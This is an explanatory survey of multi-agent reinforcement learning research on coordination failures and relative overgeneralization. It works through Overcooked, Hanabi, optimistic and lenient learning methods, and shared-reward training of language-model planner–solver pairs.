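Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found a similar problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then dish it up and serve it for 20 points. The game has no hidden cards, so the agents' conventions are mostly about where to go and who does what.

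The researchers trained agents on five kitchen layouts, some in self-play and some in populations of three. As a stand-in for human players, they trained a network to imitate recordings of people playing together. Both kinds of agent scored very well with their training partners, but with the human stand-in they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. An agent whose training partner was a separate imitation of human players did much better with the stand-in.

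The test stand-in's weakness as a partner explains only part of the drop. Even an agent that the researchers trained with the stand-in scored lower than self-play agents did together, but self-play agents paired with the stand-in scored much lower still.

Many of the mistakes came from rigid habits:

- In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents usually expected everyone to move clockwise or everyone to move anticlockwise. They kept colliding with people until the person gave way.
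- In a kitchen with two pots, self-play agents used only the top one. They waited there for soup while their human partner filled the other pot.
- In a cramped kitchen, agents insisted on stepping right and then down to deliver soup, even when someone was standing in the way and they could have gone down first.

Sixty people then each played with one of the agents. The agent trained with imitated humans outscored the other two on three of the five layouts and roughly matched the better of them on the rest. Overall, it did significantly better than both. People adapted to the self-play agents' habits, which probably made the gap smaller than it was in simulation. The analysis excluded games in which participants weren't trying to cooperate. With those games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

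Even agents that share these habits don't always get the best score together. In one version of the two-pot kitchen, an agent paired with the human stand-in outscored a team of two agents. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the stand-in's role was hard to learn by reinforcement learning. A private convention can therefore work poorly with unfamiliar partners and also score lower than another joint policy.

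The researchers also explain why self-play in chess or Go doesn't have this problem. In a zero-sum game, an opponent's unexpected mistake can only help an agent that has prepared for the worst, but in a common-payoff game, a partner's mistake lowers the agent's payoff too. In their example, an agent chooses a path because it expects its partner to help it earn 8, but gets 1 when the partner turns the other way.

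### How the same training can produce both outcomes

The cautious robots and the specialized Hanabi agents faced different partner distributions for much of their training. At the start, partners act almost at random, so the agents favour actions that do well on average. Later, a self-play agent meets a copy that behaves nearly the same way every time, so it can depend on that behaviour.

Suppose a coded hint in Hanabi gains a point if the partner responds as intended and loses a point otherwise. The code is worth using only if the partner responds correctly more than half the time. A partner choosing at random among 20 moves would respond correctly one time in 20. A trained copy that makes 5 per cent of its moves at random would do so about 95 per cent of the time.

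*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) explains why the distribution then stays narrow. Once the agents in a cooperative game reach an equilibrium, neither has a reason to try another on its own. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, each player keeps gaining by exploiting the other's weaknesses, which produces new situations to learn from.

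Agents can learn cautious and specialized behaviour in the same run. In the climbing game, early randomness ruled out the best joint action, and the agents later settled on one that could still fail badly if their choices didn't match. Hanabi agents probably get closer to the best score because they can build a code gradually, starting with hints that are useful when taken literally. The warehouse robots can't get from light loads to the heavy one through similar small improvements.

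An experiment that Hu and colleagues reported as a failure fits this account. They trained a Hanabi agent with a random partner, then a second agent with a mix of the random player and the first agent, and so on. First-level agents averaged 1.04 with themselves and 1.06 with agents from other seeds, so they played equally well with copies and strangers but had learned almost nothing useful. By the fifth level, agents averaged 7.22 with themselves and 2.04 with others. As their partners became more skilled, the agents scored higher and became more specialized. Each level had only three seeds, so this evidence is only suggestive.

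Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) avoided such poor scores in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, using a related method in which each level learns to play with the level below. They trained all the levels at the same time and got competitive results with unfamiliar partners, including a bot that plays like a human.

If the partner-distribution account is right, keeping agents more random during training should also make them less dependent on private conventions. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) tested this by giving policy-gradient agents a much larger bonus for randomness than usual. After training, the agents always took their most likely action, so random actions no longer hurt their performance. The larger bonus greatly affected cross-play between seeds and could produce strong policies that treat equivalent labels alike.

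The recipe fails in some games, including the one with ten levers. A large enough bonus leaves the nine full-value levers tied, each slightly more likely than the 0.9 lever. An agent that always takes its most likely action must then break the tie arbitrarily, and strangers will break it differently. A wide range of partners favours tolerant behaviour only if some behaviour does well across that range.

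### Training with many partners

Training agents in a population gives each one a wider range of partners, but the members may end up alike. Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four Hanabi agents, pairing agents at random within each population. The agents averaged about 23.5 with members of their own population and about 20 with members of the other, so learning alongside three other agents did not make them equally tolerant of strangers. Each population had developed its own way of using colour hints, and scores between the populations stayed fairly high partly because the agents seldom gave such hints.

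Fictitious Co-Play avoids this by preventing the partners from adapting to one another. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) first trained 32 Overcooked agents separately in self-play. They saved each agent before training, when it reached half its final reward, and at the end of training. They then trained a new agent with all 96 saved versions, which no longer learned. These partners had different conventions because they came from separate runs, and different levels of skill because they were saved at different stages.

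The researchers tested the new agent with three kinds of partners it had not trained with: a network that imitates people, a varied set of self-play agents, and untrained agents. The table gives average deliveries per game, with and without the earlier versions in the training pool.

| Test partner | All saved versions | Finished versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
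| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Variety in skill mattered a great deal. An agent that had trained with 32 separate experts still did poorly with partners who weren't experts. Also varying the experts' network designs raised deliveries with the imitated humans from 4.7 to 7.0, but it added nothing once the earlier versions were in the pool.

In a study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play agents scored significantly higher than agents trained in self-play, in an ordinary population, or with models that imitate humans, and people preferred them as partners.

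These scores measure success with new partners, so they don't show how much performance the agent gave up compared with two agents trained together. The agent should give up less if it can work out what kind of partner it has and adapt, as the warehouse robot did when it lifted once and then copied its partner.

The pool can also lack the best joint policy. In the warehouse game with two light loads per robot, an untrained robot lifts the heavy load a third of the time, which is already too rarely for its partner to benefit from lifting. If all 32 self-play robots learn to carry light loads, every saved version will lift a third of the time or less. An agent trained with that pool will also learn to carry light loads. It will work well with the whole pool but earn 4 per round instead of 10, so training with varied partners will have reinforced the safe outcome.

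Human partners can fall outside the pool for other reasons. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked kitchen where onion soup is efficient and tomato soup takes many extra moves. Every self-play partner makes onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may use only tomatoes, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent then spoils the person's soup. To prepare the agent for such a person, designers have to train it with partners whose strategies score worse in the game.

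Some methods aim to produce partners with different conventions. CoMeDi, described in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), does this by training partners to score badly in cross-play with each other. Partners could achieve low scores by sabotaging any unfamiliar teammate, so CoMeDi includes a safeguard against sabotage.

### Training in many kitchens

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work better with people if a single agent had to learn many layouts. Jha and colleagues tested this idea, which they call cross-environment cooperation. They trained agents only with copies of themselves and changed the starting positions and goals between episodes.

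In a small grid game, two agents start on opposite sides and must move to different green squares. When the layout is fixed, agents in one self-play run might learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while agents in another learn the reverse. Agents from different runs often fail when paired. Fictitious Co-Play agents did better with new partners on the layout they had trained on, but failed when the positions changed.

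Agents trained on varied layouts scored 0.931 with new partners on a layout they had not trained on. A partner that responded perfectly to either convention would score 0.955. So robustness lowered the score by at most about 2.5 per cent from that best score, in a game where self-play agents had only two conventions to choose from. Training on varied layouts took no more computing power than self-play on a single layout.

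This result complicates the partner-distribution account, because the agents trained only with copies of themselves. The likely explanation is that changing the layout has some of the same effect as relabelling. "Red goes up" is useless if the green squares are to the left and right, so the agents need a rule based on where the squares and their partner are. An agent from another run is more likely to have learned a compatible rule. Robustness therefore depends on the distribution of situations in which partners meet, as well as the distribution of partners.

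Jha and colleagues then built a generator that can produce up to $1.16\times10^{17}$ solvable Overcooked kitchens and trained every method for 3 billion steps. In their study with people, the agents trained on varied kitchens outscored population-trained agents, and people rated them higher on cooperation than agents trained by any other method.

Varied layouts aren't always enough. Jha and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which agents also trained across many Overcooked layouts but did poorly with new partners on new layouts. The study's layout generator could produce kitchens that were impossible to complete, which may be one reason its results differed from theirs. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied kitchens with varied partners. It also tests whether the agent can predict what will happen after its next move, including what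 its partner will do. An agent that predicts this well can notice when a new partner isn't following the usual convention and adjust before they collide.

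## Methods that steer learners to the better joint policy, and their price

Training with varied partners and layouts makes agents more tolerant, but it won't lead them to a joint policy that none of their partners plays. Methods that aim for the better joint policy have to weaken one of the causes of relative overgeneralization. An agent can stop valuing actions by their average reward, search longer for good combinations, or plan as if its partner will do its part. (Reward randomization works on another cause, the cost of a mismatch, by training on easier payoffs.)

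### Scoring actions by their best results

*Optimistic* learners give an action's good results more weight than its bad ones. Wiegand explored one version for co-evolution with Panait and Luke, mixing a candidate's average reward with what it would earn from an ideal partner:

$$\text{score} = (1-\delta)\times\text{average} + \delta\times\text{maximum}.$$

With $\delta = 0$ this is ordinary averaging, and with $\delta = 1$ it ignores what partners actually do. In the two-action warehouse game, the most a robot can earn is 10 from lifting and 4 from carrying. If a share $x$ of partners lift, lifting has the higher score when

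$$(1-\delta)(26x-10) + 6\delta > 0.$$

| $\delta$ | Share of partners that must lift |
|---|---|
| 0 | 38.5% |
| 0.2 | 32.7% |
| 0.4 | 23.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.4% |
| 0.6 | 3.8% |

Above 0.625, lifting scores higher even if no partner lifts, so every starting point leads to the heavy load.

The $\delta$ that a team needs varies a lot. In the climbing game with a uniform partner, agent 1 ranks a above c only if $\delta$ is above 2/3. If the partner has already settled on b, agent 1 ranks a above b only if $\delta$ is above 0.90. A setting that works at the start of training can therefore be too low later, and a designer who doesn't know the payoffs can't calculate the required value in advance.

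Setting $\delta$ to 1 doesn't always work either. In the penalty game, a and c would both score 10, and this tie is why Claus and Boutilier's agents failed to coordinate when they considered only the best possible reward. Giving the average reward some weight breaks the tie, because it favours whichever action the partner already plays more often.

A real algorithm also has to find the maximum, usually by taking the best result from several partners. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) argue in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* that this is most useful early in learning. They plotted what one agent learns about a two-peaked reward surface from the best of 5 or 20 rewards per action. The best of 20 showed both peaks clearly when the partner's choices were spread out. When those choices clustered tightly around the lower peak, even the best of 20 showed no sign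 of the higher one.

They therefore gave each candidate ten partners for the first five rounds of evolution and two from then on. In the test, a broad peak was worth 950 and a narrow one 1,050. Every version had the same budget of 17,600 evaluations, so more partners meant fewer rounds.

| Partners per candidate | Approximate rounds | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 960.3 |
| 2 | 275 | 989.2 |
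| 5 | 110 | 1,031.0 |
| 10 | 55 | 1,042.0 |
| 10, then 2 | 255 | 1,047.1 |

If every run ended on one of the peaks, these averages mean that about 10 per cent of runs reached the higher peak with a single partner and about 97 per cent with the changing schedule. The changing schedule did significantly better than every fixed number of partners from one to ten.

On three other functions, the changing schedule also beat all or nearly all the fixed numbers, but by less than 0.2 points out of 1,000. On a fifth, which had many small peaks, no version was significantly better than the changing schedule. Extra partners early in the search therefore help most when a function has a broad, inferior peak and a narrow, better one.

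### Learning less from disappointing rewards

An agent with only one partner can be optimistic by learning less from bad results. *Hysteretic Q-learning*, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, uses two learning rates. If $d$ is the difference between what an action has just earned (including the estimated value of what follows) and the current estimate, the update is

$$Q \leftarrow \begin{cases} Q + \alpha\, d & \text{if } d \ge 0,\\ Q + \beta\, d & \text{if } d < 0,\end{cases} \qquad \text{with } \beta < \alpha.$$

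Take agent 1 in the climbing game with a uniform partner. Action a earns 11, −30 or 0. If $\beta$ is a tenth of $\alpha$, its estimate settles around the value at which the upward and downward pulls balance:

$$(11 - Q) = 0.1\,[(30 + Q) + Q], \qquad \text{so } Q \approx 6.7.$$

The same calculation gives about 3.3 for b and 5.4 for c, so agent 1 now ranks a first instead of c. Agent 2 does too. Both agents rank a first only if $\beta$ is less than a seventh of $\alpha$.

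When $\beta$ is zero, estimates can only rise, and the method is the older *distributed Q-learning* of Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), who proved that it reaches the global optimum in deterministic environments. The proof doesn't extend to random rewards, where a lucky reward can make a poor joint action look good.

### A lucky reward, and leniency that fades

Panait, Sullivan and Luke tested this on a noisy version of the climbing game. The average payoffs are unchanged, but (b, b) now pays 14 half the time and 0 otherwise, while (a, a) pays 10 or 12. Agents that record only the best result of each action value b at 14 and a at 12, so they keep playing b and average 7, although they would average 11 if both played a.

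Their *lenient* learners forgive low rewards at first and become stricter with experience. Each action has its own temperature $T$, which starts at 500 and falls by 0.5 per cent each time the agent plays that action. A reward at or above the current estimate always counts. With their settings, a lower reward counts with probability

$$0.01 + 2.5^{-2T}.$$

When a reward counts, the estimate moves 5 per cent of the way towards it.

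An agent following this rule ignores at least 96 per cent of the rewards that fall below its current estimate for an action during its first 1,100 tries of that action. It uses half of them after about 1,430 tries and about 84 per cent after 1,700. If it uses a share $p$ of the zeros from (b, b), its estimate of action b settles around $14/(1+p)$, which is 13.9 at the start, 11 at around 1,300 tries and eventually 7. The agent has tried action a much less often, so the temperature for a is still high and the agent still tends to ignore low rewards from it. In the run that Panait and colleagues plot, both agents at first preferred b, then came to prefer it less, and finally settled on a.

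The experiments used 10 sets of 1,000 runs on each game, with 7,500 moves per run. In the original climbing game, lenient learners found the optimum in 99.2 per cent of runs, while tuned Q-learners found it in about one in six. In the noisy version, lenient learners found it in 93.5 per cent of runs. FMQ, an earlier method that favours actions that have once brought a high reward, found it in only about 40 per cent of noisy runs, even after extensive tuning.

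Success depends on timing, as it did when Matignon and colleagues tuned their exploration schedules. If leniency fades too soon, the agent starts counting mismatches before its partner has become reliable. If it fades too late, training ends before the agent has corrected estimates inflated by luck. The method needed over a thousand tries of an action in a game with one state. A task with many states needs a temperature for every action in every state, and most of those combinations may never be tried a thousand times.

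### Ignoring negative advantages

Deep learning makes the hysteretic approach harder to use. A Q-learner calculates each estimate partly from its own estimate for the next state, so optimism about one state spreads to the states before it. Zhao and colleagues saw this in Overcooked. The more optimistic they made a hysteretic deep Q-learner, the higher its value estimates were, and it performed worst at the most optimistic setting.

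Zhao and colleagues apply optimism to the policy instead of the value estimates. Their method, OptiMAPPO, changes MAPPO only by setting negative advantages to zero, so a result that is worse than expected no longer counts against an action.

In the warehouse game with two light loads per robot, suppose the robots start by choosing at random. Lifting then does 9.78 better than the team's average one time in three, and 6.22 worse otherwise. Carrying a light load does 3.78 better two times in three, and 6.22 worse otherwise. If the negative differences, or advantages, are set to zero, lifting averages 3.26 and each light load 2.52, so the robots shift towards lifting. A milder version multiplies negative advantages by $\eta$, between 0 and 1. Lifting still has the higher average if $\eta$ is below about 0.36.

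Clipping makes the robots more likely to learn the better joint policy but does not guarantee it. If both start with the same probability of lifting, clipping lowers the starting probability above which they learn to lift the heavy load from 5/13 (38 per cent) to 7/26 (27 per cent). Below that, lifting succeeds so rarely that carrying is reinforced more, even in a learner that ignores failures. Zhao and colleagues proved that the optimal policy is a fixed point of their method, but the policy in which both robots always carry is also a fixed point, because every action they take then earns exactly the expected reward.

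OptiMAPPO beat strong policy-gradient methods on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the other six. The tasks included Overcooked kitchens and simulated robots in which different agents control different joints. In one task, where 17 agents make a single humanoid stand up, the older methods' scores swung widely during training, while OptiMAPPO's rose much more steadily. In one kitchen, agents trained with HAPPO left all the deliveries to one cook, while the OptiMAPPO agents learned to circulate and share them.

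On a simulated cheetah with six agents, performance improved steadily as $\eta$ fell towards zero. In the kitchen, an $\eta$ of 0.8 worked as well as 0, which suggests that a little optimism can be enough. On the robot tasks, the clipped learners learned more slowly at first because they discarded much of their data.

The largest gaps in the paper are between OptiMAPPO and FACMAC, which updates each agent using its partners' current policies. On a simulated ant with two agents, OptiMAPPO scored about 6,100 and FACMAC about 310. But FACMAC is a different algorithm and ran with default settings, so optimism may explain only part of the gap. The comparison with MAPPO is fairer because OptiMAPPO and MAPPO share their settings and differ only in the clipping.

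Zhao and colleagues didn't test misleading random rewards, and they acknowledge that these could lead their method to a poor outcome. Clipping has no equivalent of the falling temperature. In the noisy climbing game, agents that settled on (b, b) would treat each 14 as a good result and learn nothing from the zeros.

### Imagining the best next state

*MaxMax Q-learning* is for agents that never see their partners' actions, even in training. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that in a deterministic world, an agent's action and its partner's together determine the next state. So an agent that picks out the best state its action could lead to has in effect assumed the best response from its partner.

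Each agent trains two networks to predict a low and a high value (the 5th and 95th percentiles) for every coordinate of the next state. It then draws 15 possible states from the range between them, adds the one that actually occurred, and updates its estimate using the best:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \max_{s'}\left[R(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

The two maxima give the method its name. $R$ is a reward function that the agent learns from experience, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards.

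In the main tests, two simulated agents had to enter a zone around a target together, with a penalty if one went in alone. The table gives average returns over eight runs; higher returns are better.

| Task | MaxMax | Hysteretic | Plain independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, penalty 0.2 | −15.7 | −19.1 | −30.9 |
| Target, penalty 0.5 | −18.0 | −50.1 | −60.3 |
| Catching moving prey | −35.3 | −49.4 | −56.6 |
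| Two-part running robot | −134.1 | −152.7 | −163.8 |

The hysteretic learner coped with the small penalty but mostly failed with the larger one, while MaxMax performed about equally well with both. MaxMax's result on the running robot is weaker, because another recent method, I2Q, scored −135.7, which is well within the margin of error of MaxMax's score.

Optimism about next states can't explain the whole improvement. Zhu and colleagues also subtracted a constant from every reward, which makes rarely visited states look better at first, and this significantly improved their results in the simplest task. With only one imagined state per update, MaxMax still beat the other methods on two of the three tasks where they tried it.

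When random variation was added to the rewards, MaxMax still found the optimum in every run, while the other methods got worse. One likely reason is that its agents average over noise when they learn the reward function and are optimistic only about which state comes next. But the added noise was small, with a standard deviation of at most 0.1, when the best outcome gave a reward of 1 per step and the inferior one at most 0.3. Random movement is a greater threat in principle, because an agent can't distinguish reaching a good position by luck from reaching it with a partner's help.

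Fifteen samples also cover less of the range as the number of coordinates grows. If a useful sample must land in the right tenth of the range on every coordinate, the chance that at least one of 15 does so is 79 per cent with one coordinate, 14 per cent with two and 1.5 per cent with three. The predicted range may also leave out the best state if partners cooperated in fewer than one in 20 of the agent's stored experiences.

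### Rewarding new combinations

Optimism can't help if the agents have never tried the best joint action. With ordinary exploration, two agents find it only when they happen to try their parts of it at the same time, and encouraging them to vary their behaviour in general may not be enough. MAVEN gives the team a shared signal so that it explores different joint behaviours, but in Zhao and colleagues' tests it got a reward of 7 per round in the climbing game, the same as plain MAPPO.

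An *exploration bonus* is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. If each robot gets a bonus for situations that are new to it, the bonus for lifting disappears once both have tried it, even if they have never lifted together. Toquebiau and colleagues instead give the team one bonus based on the agents' combined observations.

The method measures novelty by passing the combined observation through a network with fixed random weights and training a second network to predict the output. The prediction is poor for unfamiliar observations and improves with repetition. The bonus is based on how much less familiar the new observation is than the last, and is multiplied by a measure of how much the new observation differs from everything earlier in the same episode. The bonus shrinks as training goes on, so the agents gradually return to pursuing the task's own reward.

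They added this team bonus to QMIX and compared it with individual bonuses. In the task with coloured markers, where robots trained with plain QMIX nearly always settled for blue, robots trained with the team bonus reached the best markers in more than half of 11 runs. With individual bonuses they did so in only two runs, and in many of the other runs only one robot stood on a marker. On the two-peaked reward surface, four agents found the higher peak in 8 of 11 runs with the team bonus, two with plain QMIX and none with individual bonuses. The two kinds of bonus did about equally well in a box-pushing task, where one robot can move the box alone.

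The difficulty is the number of combinations. In the two-peaked task, each agent has 40 possible positions, so two agents have 1,600 combinations and four have 2.56 million. Eight successes out of 11 is a good result at that size, but a bonus for every new combination will lead a large team to try many useless ones.

### Assuming that the partner will do its part

When all agents want the same outcome, each can reasonably plan for partners that help to reach it. *Pareto Actor-Critic*, from Christianos and colleagues, builds this assumption into the policy gradient. A centralized critic learns the value of each joint action, and the algorithm then updates each agent as if its partners will choose whatever is best for the agent's own action:

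$$Q_i^+(s,a_i) = \max_{a_{-i}} Q(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

In the stag hunt, this rule assigns a value of 4 to the stag and 3 to the hare regardless of how the partner behaves, so both hunters learn to hunt the stag.

A learner with a joint critic is also optimistic, but it can distinguish a partner's mistake from bad luck. A lenient learner observes only a low reward and can't tell which caused it. In the noisy climbing game, a joint critic records the rewards for (b, b) separately from those for mismatched actions, so it can average the 14s and zeros for (b, b) to 7 and still value (a, a) at 11. Multi-agent soft Q-learning has the same advantage, since it also pairs each action with a suitable partner action.

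Christianos and colleagues report that their method reached the best equilibrium in all 21 two-action no-conflict games and in three larger games from Claus and Boutilier's paper. It was also the only one of eight algorithms to solve all three of their more complex tasks.

The rule has two limits even in small games. First, it does not determine the choice between equally good outcomes. In the penalty game, it assigns both a and c a value of 10, although small errors in the critics' estimates may be enough to lead both agents to the same action. Second, it is unsuitable when interests conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players following it would each defect, expecting the other to cooperate.

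The larger drawback is the search over joint actions, since ten agents with six actions each have about 60 million. Christianos and colleagues offer a second version that builds the team's value from smaller parts on a graph. If each part covers one pair of agents, ten agents need 45 tables of 36 entries, or 1,620 values. This version earned the second-highest returns in their tests, behind the original. But it can miss outcomes whose value doesn't break down into pairs, such as lifting a load that takes three robots.

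### Negotiating before acting

Agents can plan well in training and still fail when they act separately. *Negotiated Reasoning* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two forms of relative overgeneralization. *Perceived* relative overgeneralization happens in training, when an agent learns a plan further from the team's best than it would with an accurate picture of its partners' behaviour. *Executed* relative overgeneralization happens when the agents act, if telling an agent what the others are about to do would improve the team's result.

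Suppose two robots meet at a narrow doorway, and one must wait while the other goes through. Both have learned that either order works, and their shared plan gives each order a 50 per cent chance. The plan is optimal, but if each robot draws its action from it independently, they will both go or both wait half the time. Neither action is safer, so under the usual definitions this is miscoordination between equal optima. The term "executed relative overgeneralization" therefore covers more than relative overgeneralization in the usual sense.

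In Sheng and colleagues' method, agents start with a set of possible joint actions and repeatedly adjust their own parts in response to the others' choices. The agents have a fixed order, and each takes account of those before it. Sheng and colleagues prove that the agents reach the best joint policy if they negotiate for long enough and gradually reduce their randomness. In practice, a neural network learns to produce the result of the negotiation in one step. Its inputs include random numbers drawn by the agent and by those before it, so the robots at the doorway could act on the same coin toss.

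One test was a three-agent game whose reward had a broad peak of 0 and a narrower peak of 10. The other was a gathering task with a reward of 5 when two particles reached a landmark together and −2 when one arrived alone. The table shows average scores over five runs.

| Method | Wider best peak | Medium | Narrowest | Gathering task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated reasoning | 9.60 | 9.64 | 9.71 | 4.76 |
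| Lenient deep learning | 9.54 | 1.63 | −0.07 | −0.75 |
| Multi-agent soft Q-learning | 8.92 | −0.58 | −0.34 | −0.54 |
| MADDPG | 2.08 | −0.66 | −0.64 | 0.00 |

MADDPG's zero in the gathering task is the score for staying away from the landmark. When Sheng and colleagues removed the shared random numbers from their method, it got stuck near the lower peak in the narrowest version of the game. So the agents need to share information each time they act, or at least use random numbers they agreed on in advance. The proof covers only the idealized process, not its neural approximation. The researchers name large teams as the method's main limitation, because at least one agent has to take account of all the others.

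### How the methods compare

It is hard to say which of these newer methods is best, because researchers tested them mostly on tasks they chose themselves. Zhao's, Zhu's and Sheng's groups used different tasks, and none compared its method with the others'.

The older methods have had more independent testing, with mixed results. Hysteretic learning barely helped deep Q-learners in Zhao and colleagues' kitchen tasks, but it came second in all six of Zhu and colleagues' navigation and pursuit tasks. Lenient deep learning nearly matched negotiated reasoning when the best peak was wide and failed when it was narrow. Optimism seems to help in general, as Zhang, Li and colleagues also found in 2025, but its older forms stop working as the penalty grows or the best outcome becomes harder to reach.

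### When the partner really is unreliable

All these methods discount evidence that partners fail, so if partners keep failing after training, the agents can settle on a joint policy that is best only when partners don't fail.

Suppose that, in the penalty game with a penalty of 100, agent 2 has settled on action a but will always make 30 per cent of its moves at random. Agent 1 then gets 10 from action a in 80 per cent of rounds and −100 in 10 per cent, for an average of −2. If both agents aimed for b instead, they would average 1.6. But a hysteretic learner with $\beta$ at a tenth of $\alpha$ values action a at about 8.5, and Pareto Actor-Critic's rule values it at 10, so neither would switch to b. A lenient learner could still discover that b is better, because it eventually counts every low reward.

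How much this matters depends on how often the partner errs. In this game, action a remains the better choice as long as agent 2 makes fewer than about 21 per cent of its moves at random, even when the penalty is ten times the reward. Below that rate, a team loses more by playing safe than by being optimistic. A designer can check by testing the trained team with realistic failures and comparing its score with a cautious team's.

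Optimism may hurt or help an agent's play with new partners. The agent may learn a demanding joint policy that a new partner won't recognize, or it may learn that cooperation is worthwhile and be more willing to try it. Zhao and colleagues' Overcooked scores can't show which happens, because their agents played with the partners they had trained with.

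## Language models trained as partners

Developers also train language models in teams, often with one model planning a solution and another carrying it out. If both receive the same reward for the final answer, they are playing a common-payoff game. But each action is a whole passage of text, so no one can write out a reward table like the one for the climbing game.

### Who samples, and who gets the credit

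*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes a set-up in which each agent uses its own policy to write responses, based on what it has seen of the task and the conversation. Its messages to other agents count as part of its action.

MAGRPO, which Liu, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends GRPO to teams of language models. The agents attempt a problem together several times. The method compares each attempt's reward with the average across all the attempts and uses that same comparison to update every agent. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) notes that this avoids a centralized critic, which is resource-intensive and unstable for small models.

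Say a planner and a solver make eight attempts at a problem and get three right, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each success has an advantage of about 1.29 and each failure about −0.77. Training raises the probability of everything either agent wrote in the three successful attempts, including any bad plan that the solver ignored.

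Over many attempts, such accidents average out. Apart from scaling, the planner's update then depends on how well each plan $y_1$ does on average, given what the solver makes of it:

$$Q_1(y_1) = \sum_{y_2} \pi_2(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\,R(x, y_2).$$

Here $x$ is the problem and $y_2$ is the solver's answer. This is the usual average over a partner's behaviour, except that the solver reads the plan before it acts. But the solver can't tell whether the plan is right, so when it learns how much to rely on plans, it averages over good and bad ones that look alike.

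Comparing every agent's rewards with one shared average can also make training unstable. For example, a checker that joins only when an answer looks doubtful will take part in attempts that succeed less often, so its work looks worse than it is. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes this problem and a method that addresses it, Dr. MAS. The usual remedy is to normalize each agent's rewards separately, but those rewards are still averaged over the agent's partners.

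### When a solver stops listening

Suppose a solver gets 60 per cent of problems right on its own. If it follows the planner, it gets 90 per cent right with a good plan and 30 per cent with a bad one, so following the planner improves its results only if more than half the plans are good. If most plans are bad early in training, the solver does better by ignoring them.

The planner then has little to learn from. A good plan raises the team's success rate by 60 percentage points over a bad one when the solver always follows the plan, but by only 3 points when it follows 5 per cent of the time. The team can settle at a success rate of 60 per cent, although a good planner and a solver that always followed it would reach 90.

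This would be relative overgeneralization, but the planner has an advantage over the warehouse robots. A good plan never lowers the team's reward, even if the solver ignores it, so the planner keeps improving for as long as the solver follows some plans. The outcome depends on whether the planner becomes reliable before the solver stops listening. If both learn by the replicator dynamics at the same speed, and a share $p$ of plans (less than half) are good at the start, the pair get stuck when the solver's initial share of followed plans, $r$, satisfies

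$$1 - r \ge 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

| Good plans at the start | The pair get stuck if the solver follows no more than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 56% of plans |
| 10% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 2% |

If 5 per cent of the planner's plans are good at the start and the solver follows half of them, the share of good plans rises to about 25 per cent and then levels off, because by then the solver has stopped following the plans.

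Pretraining therefore makes a large difference. Robots that act at random are poor partners, but a pretrained model can often write a sensible plan from the start. When 40 per cent of plans are good, the trap almost disappears. A pretrained solver may also judge plans before following them. If it recognizes both good and bad plans correctly 80 per cent of the time and follows only those that look good, listening is worthwhile once 20 per cent of plans are good, instead of 50 per cent.

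But pretraining also gives the solver a better alternative to cooperating. If it can solve 80 per cent of problems alone and plans help no more than before, following every plan beats working alone only when more than 83 per cent of the plans are good.

### Lazy agents

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, measured what happens when one agent stops contributing. (This is a different group from the one that studied optimism.) They examined ReMA, an earlier method in which a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns on a maths problem. Both agents are the same Qwen2.5 model with different instructions, and every turn receives the same credit for the final answer.

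They found that the reasoning agent often became *lazy*, leaving its turn blank or repeating what the planner had written. To measure an agent's influence, they blocked the model's attention to one of that agent's turns and recorded how much the prediction of the next turn changed. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly early in training and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

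The table shows average scores on seven maths tests. The last row shows Zhang and colleagues' method, which rewards influential turns and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again.

| Training | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Pair, prompted but untrained | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| Pair, ReMA | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| Single agent, GRPO | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| Pair, new method | 58.43 | 62.49 |

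A pair could in principle match the single agent by letting one partner do all the work. ReMA's 7B pair therefore fell at least 3 points short of what a pair could achieve, and the last row suggests that the shortfall was larger. An instruction not to give trivial replies raised accuracy on the MATH500 test only slightly, from 74.4 to 75.6 per cent. Accuracy before training was 75.0 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the training objective weights turns, though it looks like a pair stuck on an inferior joint policy. ReMA divides each attempt's weight by its number of turns, so each turn of a two-turn success counts three times as much as each turn of a six-turn success. Early in training, attempts with a lazy agent were shorter, so when those attempts succeeded, training reinforced the laziness.

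Dividing by the number of turns gives each turn of a short attempt more weight, whether the attempt succeeds or fails. The rule therefore penalizes short failures more, although they also claim the opposite. It favours short attempts only if those attempts do well enough on average.

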